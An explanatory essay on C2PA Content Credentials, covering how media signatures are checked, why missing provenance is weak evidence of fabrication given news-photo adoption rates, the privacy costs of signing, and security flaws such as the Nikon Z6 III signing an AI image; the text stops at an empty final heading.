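# Why missing provenance cannot prove that media is fabricated, and what it costs in identity to close that gap

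## What a signed media file records and how it is checked

The provenance of a photograph, video or sound recording is its history: what made it, what changed it afterwards, and who vouches for that account. Digital photos have long carried some of this in Exif data, a block inside the file where a camera records its model, its settings and often its location. Exif is useful but easy to fake, because anyone can rewrite it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that technology and media companies founded in 2021, publishes a standard for adding a cryptographic signature to the record, which the public knows as Content Credentials. The signature shows which device, program or organisation vouched for the file and whether anything has changed since. It is much harder to know what to conclude from a file with no signature, and the answer depends a good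 deal on what the designers wanted signatures for.

### Where the standard came from

In November 2019 Adobe launched the Content Authenticity Initiative with The New York Times Company and Twitter. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) argued that people are misled when they do not know who altered a piece of content or what they changed. The companies proposed an opt-in system for attaching attribution data to content that creators and publishers chose to share, according to their joint announcement, quoted in MediaPost's *Adobe, NYT, Twitter Team To Authenticate Digital Content 'Attribution'*. Microsoft and the BBC meanwhile led Project Origin, which grew out of news production and distribution, according to the founding announcement reprinted in the trade magazine Pipeline. In February 2021 the two efforts combined their technical work when Adobe, Arm, the BBC,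 Intel, Microsoft and the photo-authentication company Truepic founded C2PA to write standards for "certifying the source and history" of media (C2PA, 2021).

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes the company's early prototype as a way to certify news reports, videos and transcripts, so that material from a trusted source would reach the public without tampering. Disclosing AI-generated content was a later use.

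The original aim of letting viewers confirm that media came from a particular publisher was modest and achievable. If the BBC signs its bulletins, a viewer can check whether a clip with a BBC logo really came from the BBC. This works even if nobody else signs anything, and it implies nothing about publishers who don't. Problems arise when people want to use the same signatures to sort all media into real and fake.

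### From the shutter to the signature

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the C2PA standard, crops it in an editing program and sends it to a newspaper. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, sets out what the hardware and software should do at each step.

The camera first computes a hash of the image. A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA2-256, one of three functions that C2PA allows. The same file always produces the same number, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the original. Anyone who has the original's hash can therefore test whether a file matches it.

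The camera stores its record inside the JPEG, ahead of the image data. It cannot hash the whole file, because the record would then have to contain a hash of itself. Instead, the camera reserves space for the record, leaves those bytes out of the hash, and fills them in afterwards.

Next the camera writes its assertions, which are single statements about the file. C2PA (2025) counts twenty standard kinds, two of which every manifest needs. One is a list of actions, which at this point contains only the creation of the picture. The other is the hash of the image, called a hard binding because it ties the record to this exact file. In the worked example from an earlier version of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the camera also adds a thumbnail and information about itself.

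The camera then hashes each assertion, puts those hashes in a list called the claim, and signs the claim. A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are very large, mathematically related numbers. The camera keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the claim. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the claim, but only the holder of the private key could have produced it. The assertions, claim and signature together make up the manifest.

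A public key by itself identifies nobody, so the camera includes a certificate, in which a certificate authority states that the key belongs to a particular signer. Certificates of the same type (X.509) let a web browser confirm that a bank's website belongs to the bank. The signer of a media file is normally a device or a program. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* recounts that C2PA took named people out of the core specification in January 2024. An optional identity assertion can now name them instead.

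The layers are easier to see in symbols. Write H for the hash function:

- the hard-binding assertion a₁ contains H(image);
- the claim c contains H(a₁), H(a₂) and so on, one hash for each assertion;
- the signature is s = Sign(private key, c).

If a forger retouches the picture, it no longer matches the hash in a₁. If the forger writes the new hash into a₁, then a₁ no longer matches its own hash in c. If the forger corrects c as well, the signature s is no longer valid, and making a new one requires the camera's private key. The scheme therefore exposes tampering with a signed record, but a forger can still easily delete the manifest or replace it with a new one signed with a different key.

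A signer also doesn't necessarily vouch for everything in a signed claim. C2PA separates "created" assertions, which count as the signer's own statements, from "gathered" ones, which the signer includes from elsewhere. Text that a person typed in belongs with the gathered assertions. For example, when a camera leaves its GPS reading in the ordinary Exif data, the hash can protect the reading against later changes, but under C2PA the signer is not responsible for its accuracy. The signer does assert the location if the camera copies the reading into a created assertion.

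The last step is a time-stamp. The camera sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that returns a signed statement of the date and time. This proves that the signature existed by then, but the picture may have been taken earlier. The time-stamp matters mostly because without one, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires or is revoked. A camera with no connection has to skip this step, but another program can add the time-stamp later if the certificate is still valid.

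### What the editing program adds

When the photographer crops the picture, the bytes change and the camera's hash stops matching, so the editing program has to write a new manifest. First, while it still has the original image, it checks the camera's manifest in full and records the result. It then copies the camera's manifest into the new file and adds an assertion that refers to it. C2PA calls the earlier file an "ingredient". The program also lists the crop among the actions, hashes the cropped image, and signs a new claim with its own key. The file now holds two manifests, and a checking tool will test the image against the newer one, which C2PA calls the active manifest.

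The cropped file usually no longer contains the uncropped picture, so a later viewer can verify the camera's signature on the camera's manifest but cannot recompute the original picture's hash. C2PA acknowledges in its plain-language explainer that the viewer has the editing program's record that the original matched when the program opened it, and has to decide how much to trust that record. If the file has been edited ten times, the viewer relies on ten such records.

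The record can also have gaps. An editing program may remove certain earlier assertions, for instance to protect a source, but must declare in its own claim which ones it removed. If someone crops the picture in software that doesn't support Content Credentials, the record will have no entry for the crop. C2PA holds that whoever signs the file next implicitly vouches for the missing step.

### What the checking tool does

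A checking tool may be a website, an app or part of a social platform. It finds the active manifest and uses the public key from the certificate to verify the signature on the claim. It rehashes every assertion and compares the results with the list in the claim. It checks the time-stamp and any revocation notice to see whether the certificate was good at the time of signing. It rehashes the image. It also tries to trace the certificate, through any intermediate authorities, to a certificate authority on its trust list, the list of authorities it accepts. C2PA distinguishes three states that a manifest can reach, each including the one before.

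| State | What the tool has established |
|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest follows the rules of the format, and its assertions and ingredients meet their requirements. |
| Valid | The signature fits, nobody has changed the manifest since signing, and the certificate was in force and unrevoked. |
| Trusted | The signer's certificate also leads back to an authority on the tool's trust list. |

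C2PA grades the photograph separately, calling it a valid asset if the image still matches its hash and the active manifest is at least valid. Software does not have to show users all of these grades. According to Docs.rs' *ValidationState*, the c2pa programming library reports only Invalid, Valid and Trusted.

A manifest can be valid without being trusted. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and write a certificate for them in the name of a famous newspaper. A manifest signed with those keys can be valid, but the trust list stops it from counting as the newspaper's. "Trusted" therefore describes where a certificate came from, judged against a particular list. C2PA maintains an official one. To get a certificate under it, the maker of a camera or program has to show that the product meets C2PA's security requirements, and the certificate records which security level the product reached. C2PA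 froze an older, interim list on 1 January 2026, and files from that period still pass, but only under what it calls the legacy trust model. Users may also add authorities of their own or keep a private list of signers they have decided to accept. Two people with different lists can therefore get different answers about the same file, even when both their tools work correctly.

### What a valid signature leaves open

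People who ask whether a photo is "verified" tend to combine four questions: whether the file has changed since signing, who signed it, whether its assertions are true, and whether the event in the picture happened. Cryptographic checks cover the first two, using the hash to detect changes and the signature and certificate to identify the signer. But they identify the signer only by a key, so if a thief copies the key, the thief's signatures look the same as the owner's until someone revokes the certificate.

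Whether to believe the assertions depends on how far one trusts the signer. A camera with its clock set wrong will sign the wrong date. If a photographer types in the wrong town, the manifest will record the wrong town, and nobody can alter that manifest without detection. C2PA's diagram of its trust model places the viewer outside the specified part, where they use the signer's identity and any other available information to judge whether the assertions are true. Young and colleagues likewise write that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true", and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

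Even accurate, validly signed assertions do not show that the event happened. The press photographer could have hired two actors to stage a street fight. The camera would still have taken the picture, the program would still have cropped it, every hash would match and every assertion would be accurate, but the fight would be an invention. There are cruder ways to get a valid signature on a misleading picture, and at least one camera has signed an AI image, but the staged fight is more instructive because nothing in the scheme has failed. A signature is useful because it gives viewers someone to hold to account for a picture, but they must still judge the picture themselves.

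### Watermarks, fingerprints and detectors

Content Credentials often get confused with invisible watermarks, fingerprints and AI detectors. An invisible watermark is a slight change to the pixels or sound that software can read but people cannot notice. Software computes a fingerprint from the content, without changing the file, and searches a database for a match. Near-copies give near-identical fingerprints, so the search can find a picture even after someone has resized it. If a manifest goes missing, a watermark can carry a reference to a stored copy, and a fingerprint can lead to one. C2PA calls watermarks and fingerprints used this way soft bindings, and does not let them replace the hash. Young and colleagues favor pairing a signed manifest with a watermark, and regard fingerprints as too weak for high-confidence results, though useful to forensic investigators. AI detectors estimate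 from the content whether a generator made it, so they need no cooperation from whoever made the file, but they can be wrong. A tool that reads Content Credentials only reads what a signer put there. It does not analyze the content for signs of AI generation, as IPTC (2026), the press industry's technical standards body, has repeatedly explained to broadcasters and publishers.

A file may have no manifest because nobody signed it or because the manifest was lost on the way to the viewer. The checking tool then has no signature to verify and no hash to compare, so it cannot tell whether the file was altered. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials. It adds that signing is optional and that nobody should judge a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has credentials. The World Privacy Forum argues that missing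 credentials do count against a file, because C2PA treats a break in the chain as a sign of possible untrusted changes. IPTC hopes that in future the absence of credentials "will be signal enough" that content might not be trustworthy. Whether that inference could ever be sound depends on how much genuine material reaches viewers without credentials.

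## News photos without credentials: what their absence can tell us

Almost no photos on news websites had Content Credentials in July 2026. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists 15 images with a manifest among the 6,845 its crawler had downloaded, or 0.22%. By 1 November the share had risen to 0.54% of 7,350 images, or about 40, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), the home page of the same crawl. Genuine news photos normally have no credential, which limits what a viewer can infer when one is missing.

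### How IPTC counted

IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) describes a monthly crawl of major news publishers around the world. In November the crawler reached 477 of the 554 sites on its list. From each site it takes up to 20 articles from the last 30 days and downloads the lead image identified in each page's code. It skips pictures further down the page, which are often advertisements or parts of the site's design. It searches each file for a manifest and for ordinary caption and credit fields.

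Lead images are the most likely to have come from a photo agency with their metadata intact, so counting every picture on the page would probably give a lower share. The measured share could also be too low, because some publishers send crawlers different files from the ones readers get, and searching the file itself will miss a manifest stored elsewhere. With only 15 hits, chance alone could have produced anything from about 8 to 25. These errors don't affect the inference much, because the result is nearly the same for any share under 5%.

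The crawler cannot distinguish an image whose manifest was stripped out by a website from one that never had a manifest. IPTC could not find even plain captions or credits on the images of 377 of the 477 publishers.

The July signatures also suggest that 0.22% is too high for genuine photographs. OpenAI, which signs the pictures its AI systems generate, signed six of the 15 images. IPTC signed four, all from its own website, which is on the crawl's list. Adobe signed three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker was among the signers, although a file signed by Adobe's software may contain an earlier manifest from a camera. Thirteen of the manifests passed validation. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate and one belonged to an image that had changed after signing.

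### From a missing credential to a probability

Suppose that before checking a photo for a credential, a viewer puts the chance that it is fabricated at 10%. Fabricated means that somebody made or altered the photo to pass for a record of something that did not happen. Among 1,000 photos like this one, 100 are fabricated and 900 are genuine. Assume for now that no fabricated photo carries a credential. If 0.22% of genuine photos carry one, that is about two of the 900. The viewer finds no credential, so the photo is one of the other 998, of which 100 are fabricated. The probability that it is fabricated has risen from 10% to 10.02%.

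The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. Write f for the share of fabricated files that reach viewers with a readable credential, and g for the same share of genuine files. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a missing credential is if the file is fabricated than if it is genuine:

likelihood ratio = (1 − f) / (1 − g)

A viewer converts the starting probability to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. A 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. If f is zero and g is 50%, the ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 9 and the probability becomes 2/11, or about 18%. The table gives the results for other values of g, with f still at zero, for a viewer who starts at 10% and one who starts at 1%.

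| Genuine files that arrive with a credential (g) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fabrication, starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% (July 2026) | 1.002 | 10.02% | 1.00% |
| 18% | 1.22 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% | 2% |
| 90% | 10 | 53% | 9% |
| 99% | 100 | 92% | 50% |

If a viewer initially thinks a photo has a 10% chance of being fabricated, the lack of credentials should make fabrication seem more likely than not only once about 89% of genuine photos carry them. If the initial estimate is 1%, the threshold rises to 99%. A missing credential proves fabrication only if every genuine photo has one, because otherwise the unsigned photo could be genuine.

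Suppose photographers sign 90% of genuine photos, but only a fifth of the credentials reach the viewer. Then g is 18%, and the 18% row shows that a missing credential raises the viewer's estimate that a photo is fabricated from 10% to 12%. At that survival rate, the estimate would still be only about 12% if photographers signed every photo. Camera makers therefore cannot make a missing credential informative by themselves, because websites and platforms would also have to preserve the credentials.

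A credential can be strong evidence that a photo is genuine, even at an adoption rate so low that its absence means almost nothing. Suppose g is still 0.22% and one fabricated photo in 10,000 carries a valid camera credential. A credential is then 22 times as likely on a genuine photo as on a fabricated one, and finding one lowers the viewer's estimate of the probability that the photo is fabricated from 10% to 0.5%.

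The viewer's estimates after the two possible results of the check, weighted by how often each result occurs, must average to the 10% they started with. Otherwise, the viewer could predict which way the check would move their estimate on average, and should have adjusted it already. So when only two files in 1,000 have a credential, finding one can change the estimate a lot, but the lack of one in the other 998 can barely change it.

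### When AI labels turn the inference round

Some fabricated files carry credentials. IPTC lists OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft as companies that embed Content Credentials in AI-generated content. If someone fabricates a scene with one of their generators and posts the file unaltered, it will contain a signed record that AI made it.

Suppose half of all fabrications reach viewers with such a label, while g stays at 0.22%. Of the original 1,000 photos, 50 of the 100 fabricated ones now have a credential. The unsigned group then contains 50 fabricated photos and 898 genuine ones, so an unsigned photo has about a 5% chance of being fabricated, and the missing credential is now mild evidence that the photo is genuine.

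Probably fewer than half of fabrications keep their labels, because a forger who wants to deceive people can delete the manifest or take a screenshot, and AI labels get lost in transit just as camera credentials do. But because g is so low, absence still favors authenticity as long as f is above 0.22%, or about one labeled fabrication in 450. If 1% of fabrications kept their labels, the viewer's estimate of the chance that the photo is fabricated would fall from 10% to 9.93%, which is too small a change to notice.

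The July signers are consistent with this, since OpenAI alone signed six of the 15 manifests. Those six images need not have been fabrications, because a news site can illustrate a story with an AI picture without passing it off as a photograph. Still, missing credentials may currently be slight evidence that an image is real, contrary to the rule "no credentials, so probably fake."

### Sources that sign everything

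The calculation so far assumes that the photo could come from anywhere. When the viewer knows where a file is supposed to come from, g is the share for that source alone. According to IPTC, the French public broadcaster France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast. Suppose 99% of the broadcasts on its website have a readable manifest. If someone sends a viewer a file without a manifest and says it came from that website, a 10% suspicion that the file is fabricated should rise to 92%.

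The American, Australian, Canadian and British cyber-security agencies make a similar point about individuals, advising in a joint information sheet for organizations that a person who consistently signs their own media makes it harder for anyone else to pass off a fake image of them as legitimate (NSA, ACSC, CCCS and NCSC-UK, 2025). The benefit depends on how consistently they sign. If an official signs half of their videos, a missing signature has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of fabrication, and if they sign 99%, the ratio is 100.

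The inference works only if every step between the publisher and the viewer preserves the file's credentials. If a clip of the same French broadcast is posted on a social platform that strips metadata, it will lack a manifest whether or not it is genuine.

The policy of signing everything also has to hold in practice. IPTC's own website is a good place to check, because IPTC advises newsrooms on how to sign their pictures and reports that it signs every image attached to its blog posts. In the November crawl, IPTC (2026) recorded manifests on four of the five images sampled from that site. If 80% were the true rate, a missing manifest would raise a viewer's estimate that an image is an impostor from 10% to 36%, well short of the 92% one might expect for a source that signs everything. The fifth image was also on IPTC's own website, so a viewer who called it an impostor would have been wrong.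 The crawler filed all four manifests under "other_invalid", a category for miscellaneous validation failures. Five images are far too few for a reliable rate.

Older kinds of metadata suggest what to expect from publishers. In IPTC's November ranking, the German newspaper taz had ordinary photo metadata on all 20 of its sampled images. USA Today had credit information on none of its images in a similar 2019 survey by the French company IMATAG, and on 74% to 95% in the four 2026 runs that IPTC compared. So individual publishers can get close to complete coverage. But coverage across the industry has barely changed. Images with a credit or copyright line made up 8% of IMATAG's sample in 2018 and 7.7% of IPTC's in September 2026. Content Credentials may spread faster than photo credits did, but for now a high g seems much more realistic for particular publishers than for the web as a whole.

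### Where the wrongful suspicions fall

Suppose signing does become common. Of 10,000 genuine photos, 9,500 come from people who sign 95% of the time, perhaps because they have recent phones and no reason to change the settings. The other 500 come from people who sign 5% of the time. About 90% of the photos then have credentials, which looks like a success. By the earlier arithmetic, a viewer who initially gives a photo a 10% chance of being fabricated should now think an unsigned one slightly more likely fabricated than not.

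The first group produces 475 unsigned photos (5% of 9,500), and the second group also produces 475 (95% of 500). If viewers distrust every unsigned photo, half of the genuine photos they wrongly suspect come from the second group, which took only 5% of all the genuine photos. A genuine photo from the second group is 19 times as likely to be suspected as one from the first.

A viewer who knew which group an unsigned photo came from should raise their estimate of the chance that it is fabricated from 10% to 69% for the first group, but only to 10.5% for the second. A checking tool has only a file with no manifest, so it can't distinguish the groups. The average of 54% is too low for the first group and far too high for the second.

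People who rarely sign their photos may have reasons that have little to do with whether the photos are genuine. They might own old phones, or work for an outlet that can't afford to rebuild its publishing system. IPTC puts the price of a certificate for a publisher's identity assertions at hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects most of the cost to come from fitting signing into the newsroom's production process. The World Privacy Forum describes a camera maker that planned to offer signing on certain models only to selected media outlets, under a separate license. Other people could sign but choose not to because they don't want anyone to trace a picture back to them.

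### Why silence can become incriminating

Economists have studied the similar problem of what buyers should conclude when a seller withholds information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples. They know that the seller knows the exact number and cannot get away with a false label, but the seller may leave the label off.

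A seller whose box holds 100 apples will say so on the label, because buyers would otherwise pay only for an average box. Once the full boxes are labeled, the fullest unlabeled box holds 99 apples, so its seller has the same reason to label it. The same reasoning applies to 98 apples, then 97, and so on, until buyers assume that an unlabeled box is empty. In Grossman's example, buyers also take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

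Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer, with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism," assumes that the salesman withholds information only when it is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Applied to photos, this argument supports IPTC's hope that a missing credential will one day be a warning. Honest photographers would sign to distinguish themselves from forgers, and each signature would make the remaining unsigned photos look worse, until only forgers left theirs unsigned. This might not require a law. Grossman concluded that when disclosure costs nothing, making it compulsory adds very little to an ordinary ban on lying. This is an attractive argument for accountable authorship because honest people lose nothing and the public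 learns whom it can hold responsible.

But both economists state that the result needs strong assumptions. Grossman considers only disclosures that cost almost nothing to make and verify, by a seller whom buyers know to be informed. Milgrom's skeptical buyer must be able to detect that the salesman is withholding something. Two later papers relaxed these conditions, and in both of them silence no longer shows that the seller has something bad to hide.

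In 1985 Ronald Dye considered company managers who may or may not have news. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without giving it away. Viewers of an unsigned photo have the same problem, because it may have come from a phone that can't sign. Suppose signing is free but half of genuine photos come from such phones. Everyone else with a genuine photo signs it, and the process stops there. An unsigned photo then has an 18% chance of being fabricated, as in the table, and viewers can't learn anything more from the missing signature.

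In a 1983 paper, Robert Verrecchia examined what happens when disclosure costs a company money, for example because competitors learn from it. A manager then discloses only news good enough to justify the cost, so investors can't tell whether silence means bad news or moderately good news.

An example with invented numbers shows how the burden of signing stops the process for photographs. Suppose being fully believed is worth 100 points to every photographer, and being half believed is worth 50. The burden of signing varies evenly across photographers, from 0 to 100 points. At first nobody signs, and viewers think each photo is 90% likely to be genuine, so signing would gain a photographer 10 points. The tenth of photographers whose burden is below 10 therefore sign. Without their photos, fabrications make up 11% of the unsigned group instead of 10%, so a signature is now worth 11 points,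 and about another 1% of photographers sign. The process soon settles, with one genuine photo in nine signed and an 11% chance that an unsigned photo is fabricated. The other photographers are honest and able to sign, but for them the burden outweighs the gain.

If the most a photographer can lose by signing falls from 100 points to 50, the process can settle in two places. Starting from nothing, it stops with about 26% of genuine photos signed. But if something else, such as a default setting or a law, pushes the share past about 85%, suspicion of unsigned photos grows strong enough to make everyone sign. Viewers would gain a great deal, since every remaining unsigned photo would be a fabrication. At the 26% level, a photographer who would lose 50 points by signing leaves their photos unsigned, and viewers believe them 87% of the time, which is worth 87 points. When everyone signs, viewers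 fully believe that photographer, but the loss from signing leaves them with only 50 points. Photographers who lose nothing by signing do so in both cases and have 100 points each time. The public's gain therefore comes largely at the expense of the people for whom signing is hardest.

For some people, the main drawback of credentials is the risk of being identified. A manifest normally names a device or program, but that can be enough to trace a person. The World Privacy Forum cites an election expert who tested C2PA on an observation mission and warned of "the threat of persecution through metadata" that can identify a particular smartphone and its owner. Somebody who films soldiers at a checkpoint may reasonably decide that this risk outweighs any benefit of being believed. A rule that treats missing credentials as proof of fabrication would make them choose between putting themselves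 in danger and being disbelieved.

Supporters of credentials know about this problem. IPTC quotes Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly at the photo agency Getty Images: "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." Reinitz suggests that photographers prove their identity privately to a news organization, which then publicly signs the picture. Many people would then have to reveal less about themselves, and somebody would still be accountable for the picture. But a witness in a small town may not find a news organization that wants the picture and can keep the secret. The choice would also be less stark if signatures revealed less, for example if a system could vouch for a camera without identifying it.

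More witnesses with signing cameras would not necessarily solve the problem either. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) considers several senders who can each disclose verifiable information. When disclosure has a downside for the sender, under some conditions each sender discloses less as the others disclose more, and adding senders can leave the audience worse off. If ten people film the same arrest, each has some reason to let another take the risk of releasing signed footage.

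### How tools treat a missing credential

People who build and promote the standard usually say that missing credentials mean nothing. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* says that credentials give a positive signal about where an image came from, but not a negative signal about its authenticity. It compares an image without credentials to a box of cereal without a nutrition label. The shopper doesn't know what is in the box, but has no particular reason to think the cereal is bad.

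At 0.54% adoption, a missing credential doesn't show that a photo is fabricated. The cereal comparison is a little misleading, though, because many countries require nutrition labels on packaged food. A shopper there who found one unlabeled box among labeled ones would have good reason not to buy it. Whether a missing label means anything depends on how many other boxes have one, and promoting Content Credentials is meant to raise that number for photos.

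Four cyber-security agencies (NSA, ACSC, CCCS and NCSC-UK) advise that a lack of provenance should not automatically make media less trusted, since people may withhold it for privacy or commercial reasons, or may lack the technology. They also expect that if credentials become widespread, the public may regard media without them as suspect unless there is a reasonable justification. People without credentials would then have to explain why, and the explanation may be what they need to keep private.

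The World Privacy Forum holds that missing credentials already count against a file, but its main example doesn't quite show this. The example, from C2PA's guidance for designers, is a file whose manifest somebody has tampered with, or whose signer is not on the trust list. The viewer sees a step marked as invalid, with a note about an untrusted edit. A tool that flags a problem in a manifest need not flag a file that has no manifest at all.

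The World Privacy Forum has better evidence for its worry in its account of an early adopter that shows credentials only if the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. On that service, a photographer whose software has a valid but unlisted certificate looks the same as one who never signed. The same election expert also objected that warnings about "unknown" origin, which appeared because certificates were not on an approved list, would confuse viewers and make them distrustful. In both cases, a product's designers handled unlisted certificates in a way that might make viewers doubt the picture. C2PA's standard neither requires nor prevents this.

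A platform can also penalize unsigned files without showing anyone a warning. IPTC tells social platforms that credentials can help moderators distinguish verified publishers from "content of unknown origin". That is a sensible use of a real signal when moderators have long queues. But if a platform uses the same signal to rank posts, promoting signed posts pushes unsigned ones down. Witnesses whose photos lack credentials would then lose readers, even if the platform could truthfully say that it treats credentials only as a positive signal.

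Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools show the public only high-confidence results, or clearly mark any weaker ones. They also want the industry to work on display choices and media education so that people do not discredit authentic media for lacking provenance. These measures would at least keep a tool from presenting missing data as evidence of fabrication, although viewers may still draw their own conclusions when some pictures have a badge and others don't. For an unsigned photo from an unknown phone, the tool can accurately report that it found no credentials, and should probably add nothing more. For a file that someone says came from France Télévisions' website, it could fairly add that the broadcaster normally signs its daily news.

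## The Nikon Z6 III: a valid signature on an AI image

A credential can be strong evidence that a photo is genuine only if fabricated photos almost never carry one. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane, and verification tools accepted the signature as valid.

### What happened to Nikon's certificates

Nikon added signing to the Z6 III in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. The camera was the first Nikon product with the feature, which was meant mainly for media organizations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. Nikon confirmed a fault eight days later and suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack had at first obtained a signature only for a picture from another camera, one without a certificate. Within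 weeks, Horshack obtained one for the AI image.

Horshack used a firmware flaw that let the camera sign a picture its sensor had not captured. This did not require breaking the hash function or copying the camera's private key. The hash matched, the signature matched the claim, and the certificate belonged to a Nikon camera, but the implied statement that the camera had taken the picture was false.

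Shortly before 22 September, Nikon told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the service. It wrote that credentials on their existing images were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance." This included genuine photographs taken by people who had used the camera as Nikon intended. Nikon probably had little choice, since its signature looked the same on forged and real pictures.

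Revoking a certificate has no effect unless verification tools check for the revocation. According to PetaPixel, the tools then available did not check by default, although C2PA's software development kit included code to do so. When Horshack forced the check, the signed images failed, as they should have. Horshack then asked the developers of one open-source tool to run the check by default.

Months after the revocation, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, compared two tools that conform to the C2PA standard. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature on the AI image as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither result showed the revocation, so a user who tried both tools could not have known which to believe. The researchers date the revocation to November 2025 and the comparison to "over six months later", but their summary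 is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after November. Counting from Nikon's September email gives about seven months, which fits better.

Nikon had still not restored the service by 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). The camera's next firmware came out in October, and the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) do not include a fix for signing.

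### An independent security analysis

Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the C2PA standard itself has weaknesses, so the problem may not be limited to Nikon. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), and one member works at the US National Security Agency. Krawetz runs an image-forensics service and has evaluated C2PA since 2021, according to UMBC (2026).

Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, a selection of checking tools, and version 0.1 of the conformance program, through which C2PA certifies products. They altered signed files to see what the tools would report. They also carried out the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In such an analysis, researchers model a protocol mathematically and add an adversary who can intercept and change messages but cannot break the cryptography. Software then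 searches for cases where the honest parties disagree about what happened.

The team found two security claims in C2PA's specifications and added three goals that it considers essential for any provenance system.

| Goal | Whose goal | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA's | Checking tools can detect tampering with the credentials. |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA's | Checking tools can detect changes to the bytes that the hash covers. |
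| Timestamp agreement | Added | The signer and the checking tool agree on the time-stamp. |
| Validator consistency | Added | Conforming tools with the same version and trust lists agree about any given claim. |
| Strong file integrity | Added | Checking tools can detect a change to any byte, including ordinary metadata. |

The team concludes that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. The two that C2PA set for itself fail because conforming tools need not check for revoked certificates, so an adversary with a compromised key can sign anything and pass. The researchers describe the underlying cryptography as "battle tested", and if the key is safe, a tool will still notice when someone retouches a signed photograph. It's fairer to say that C2PA cannot guarantee its two goals once a key or a device has gone wrong.

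### Why revocation checks are optional

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. It permits only one method, asking an online service about a particular certificate, which reveals to the service that someone is looking at a file from that signer. The specification forbids the main alternative, in which a tool downloads a list of all revoked certificates and searches it privately. Golaszewski and colleagues think the forbidden method protects privacy better because it reveals less. They seem right about viewers' privacy, but photographers' privacy is harder to protect because revoking one camera's certificate requires a way to identify that camera.

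C2PA also had a reason for letting old signatures survive a revocation. In notes on an earlier version of the standard, it explains that a manifest can remain valid indefinitely, even if the signer's credentials later expire or are revoked. If a thief copies a newspaper's key in June, the signature on a picture with a time-stamp proving that the newspaper signed it in March is still as trustworthy as before. Invalidating that signature would punish the newspaper for the theft.

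This reasoning does not help with a camera that was faulty from the first day, because none of its early signatures are safe to keep. The notes allow revocation to cover only some signatures, chosen by time-stamp, so an authority can treat cases differently. These distinctions have no effect if a tool doesn't check for revocation.

### Dates, places and files that expire

An outside service adds the time-stamp after the camera signs its data, and nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. The team's formal analysis showed that someone could therefore replace it without detection. The team confirmed this on a real file, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's checking tool displayed the altered date without a warning.

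An honest authority will not backdate a timestamp, so replacing a file's timestamp with a new one from such an authority should make the file look newer than it is. The new timestamp is still true in a sense, because the signature did exist by that date. But a viewer who reads it as the date of the photograph could think an old flood happened today. The researchers propose putting the time evidence inside the signed assertions, where nobody could swap it.

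C2PA lets a signer leave some bytes out of the hash, partly so that people can later remove sensitive details such as where they took a picture. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the GPS reading. Golaszewski and colleagues changed this reading in a signed Pixel photo, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming tool, displayed the false location without detecting the change. The same exclusion that lets photographers protect their privacy also lets someone deceive viewers with a false location. The researchers suggest using additional signatures to allow only removal. Until then, tools could at least avoid displaying unprotected details next to protected ones as if they were equally reliable.

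Credentials can also fail without an attack. An image from a pilot program by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025. A year later, the unchanged file failed in two checking tools. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so a credential that lasts less than 12 months is of limited use for those records.

The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. C2PA designed trusted time-stamps to prevent this problem by letting tools check signatures indefinitely. A likely explanation is that the Arizona image had no time-stamp, or none that the tools accepted. Either way, a viewer in 2026 would have seen a failed check on an authentic government image. A failed check is therefore poor evidence of fabrication unless the tool can show why it failed.

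Golaszewski and colleagues found that the conformance program, which might be expected to catch problems like these, set no security requirements for checking tools and relied largely on what companies reported about their own products, without examining the source code or how the products worked. They recommend independent security audits and advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures and legal evidence. That advice seems sensible for courts but perhaps too strict for newsrooms, because an editor who already phones the photographer and checks the location loses nothing by reading the credentials too.

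### What later versions fixed

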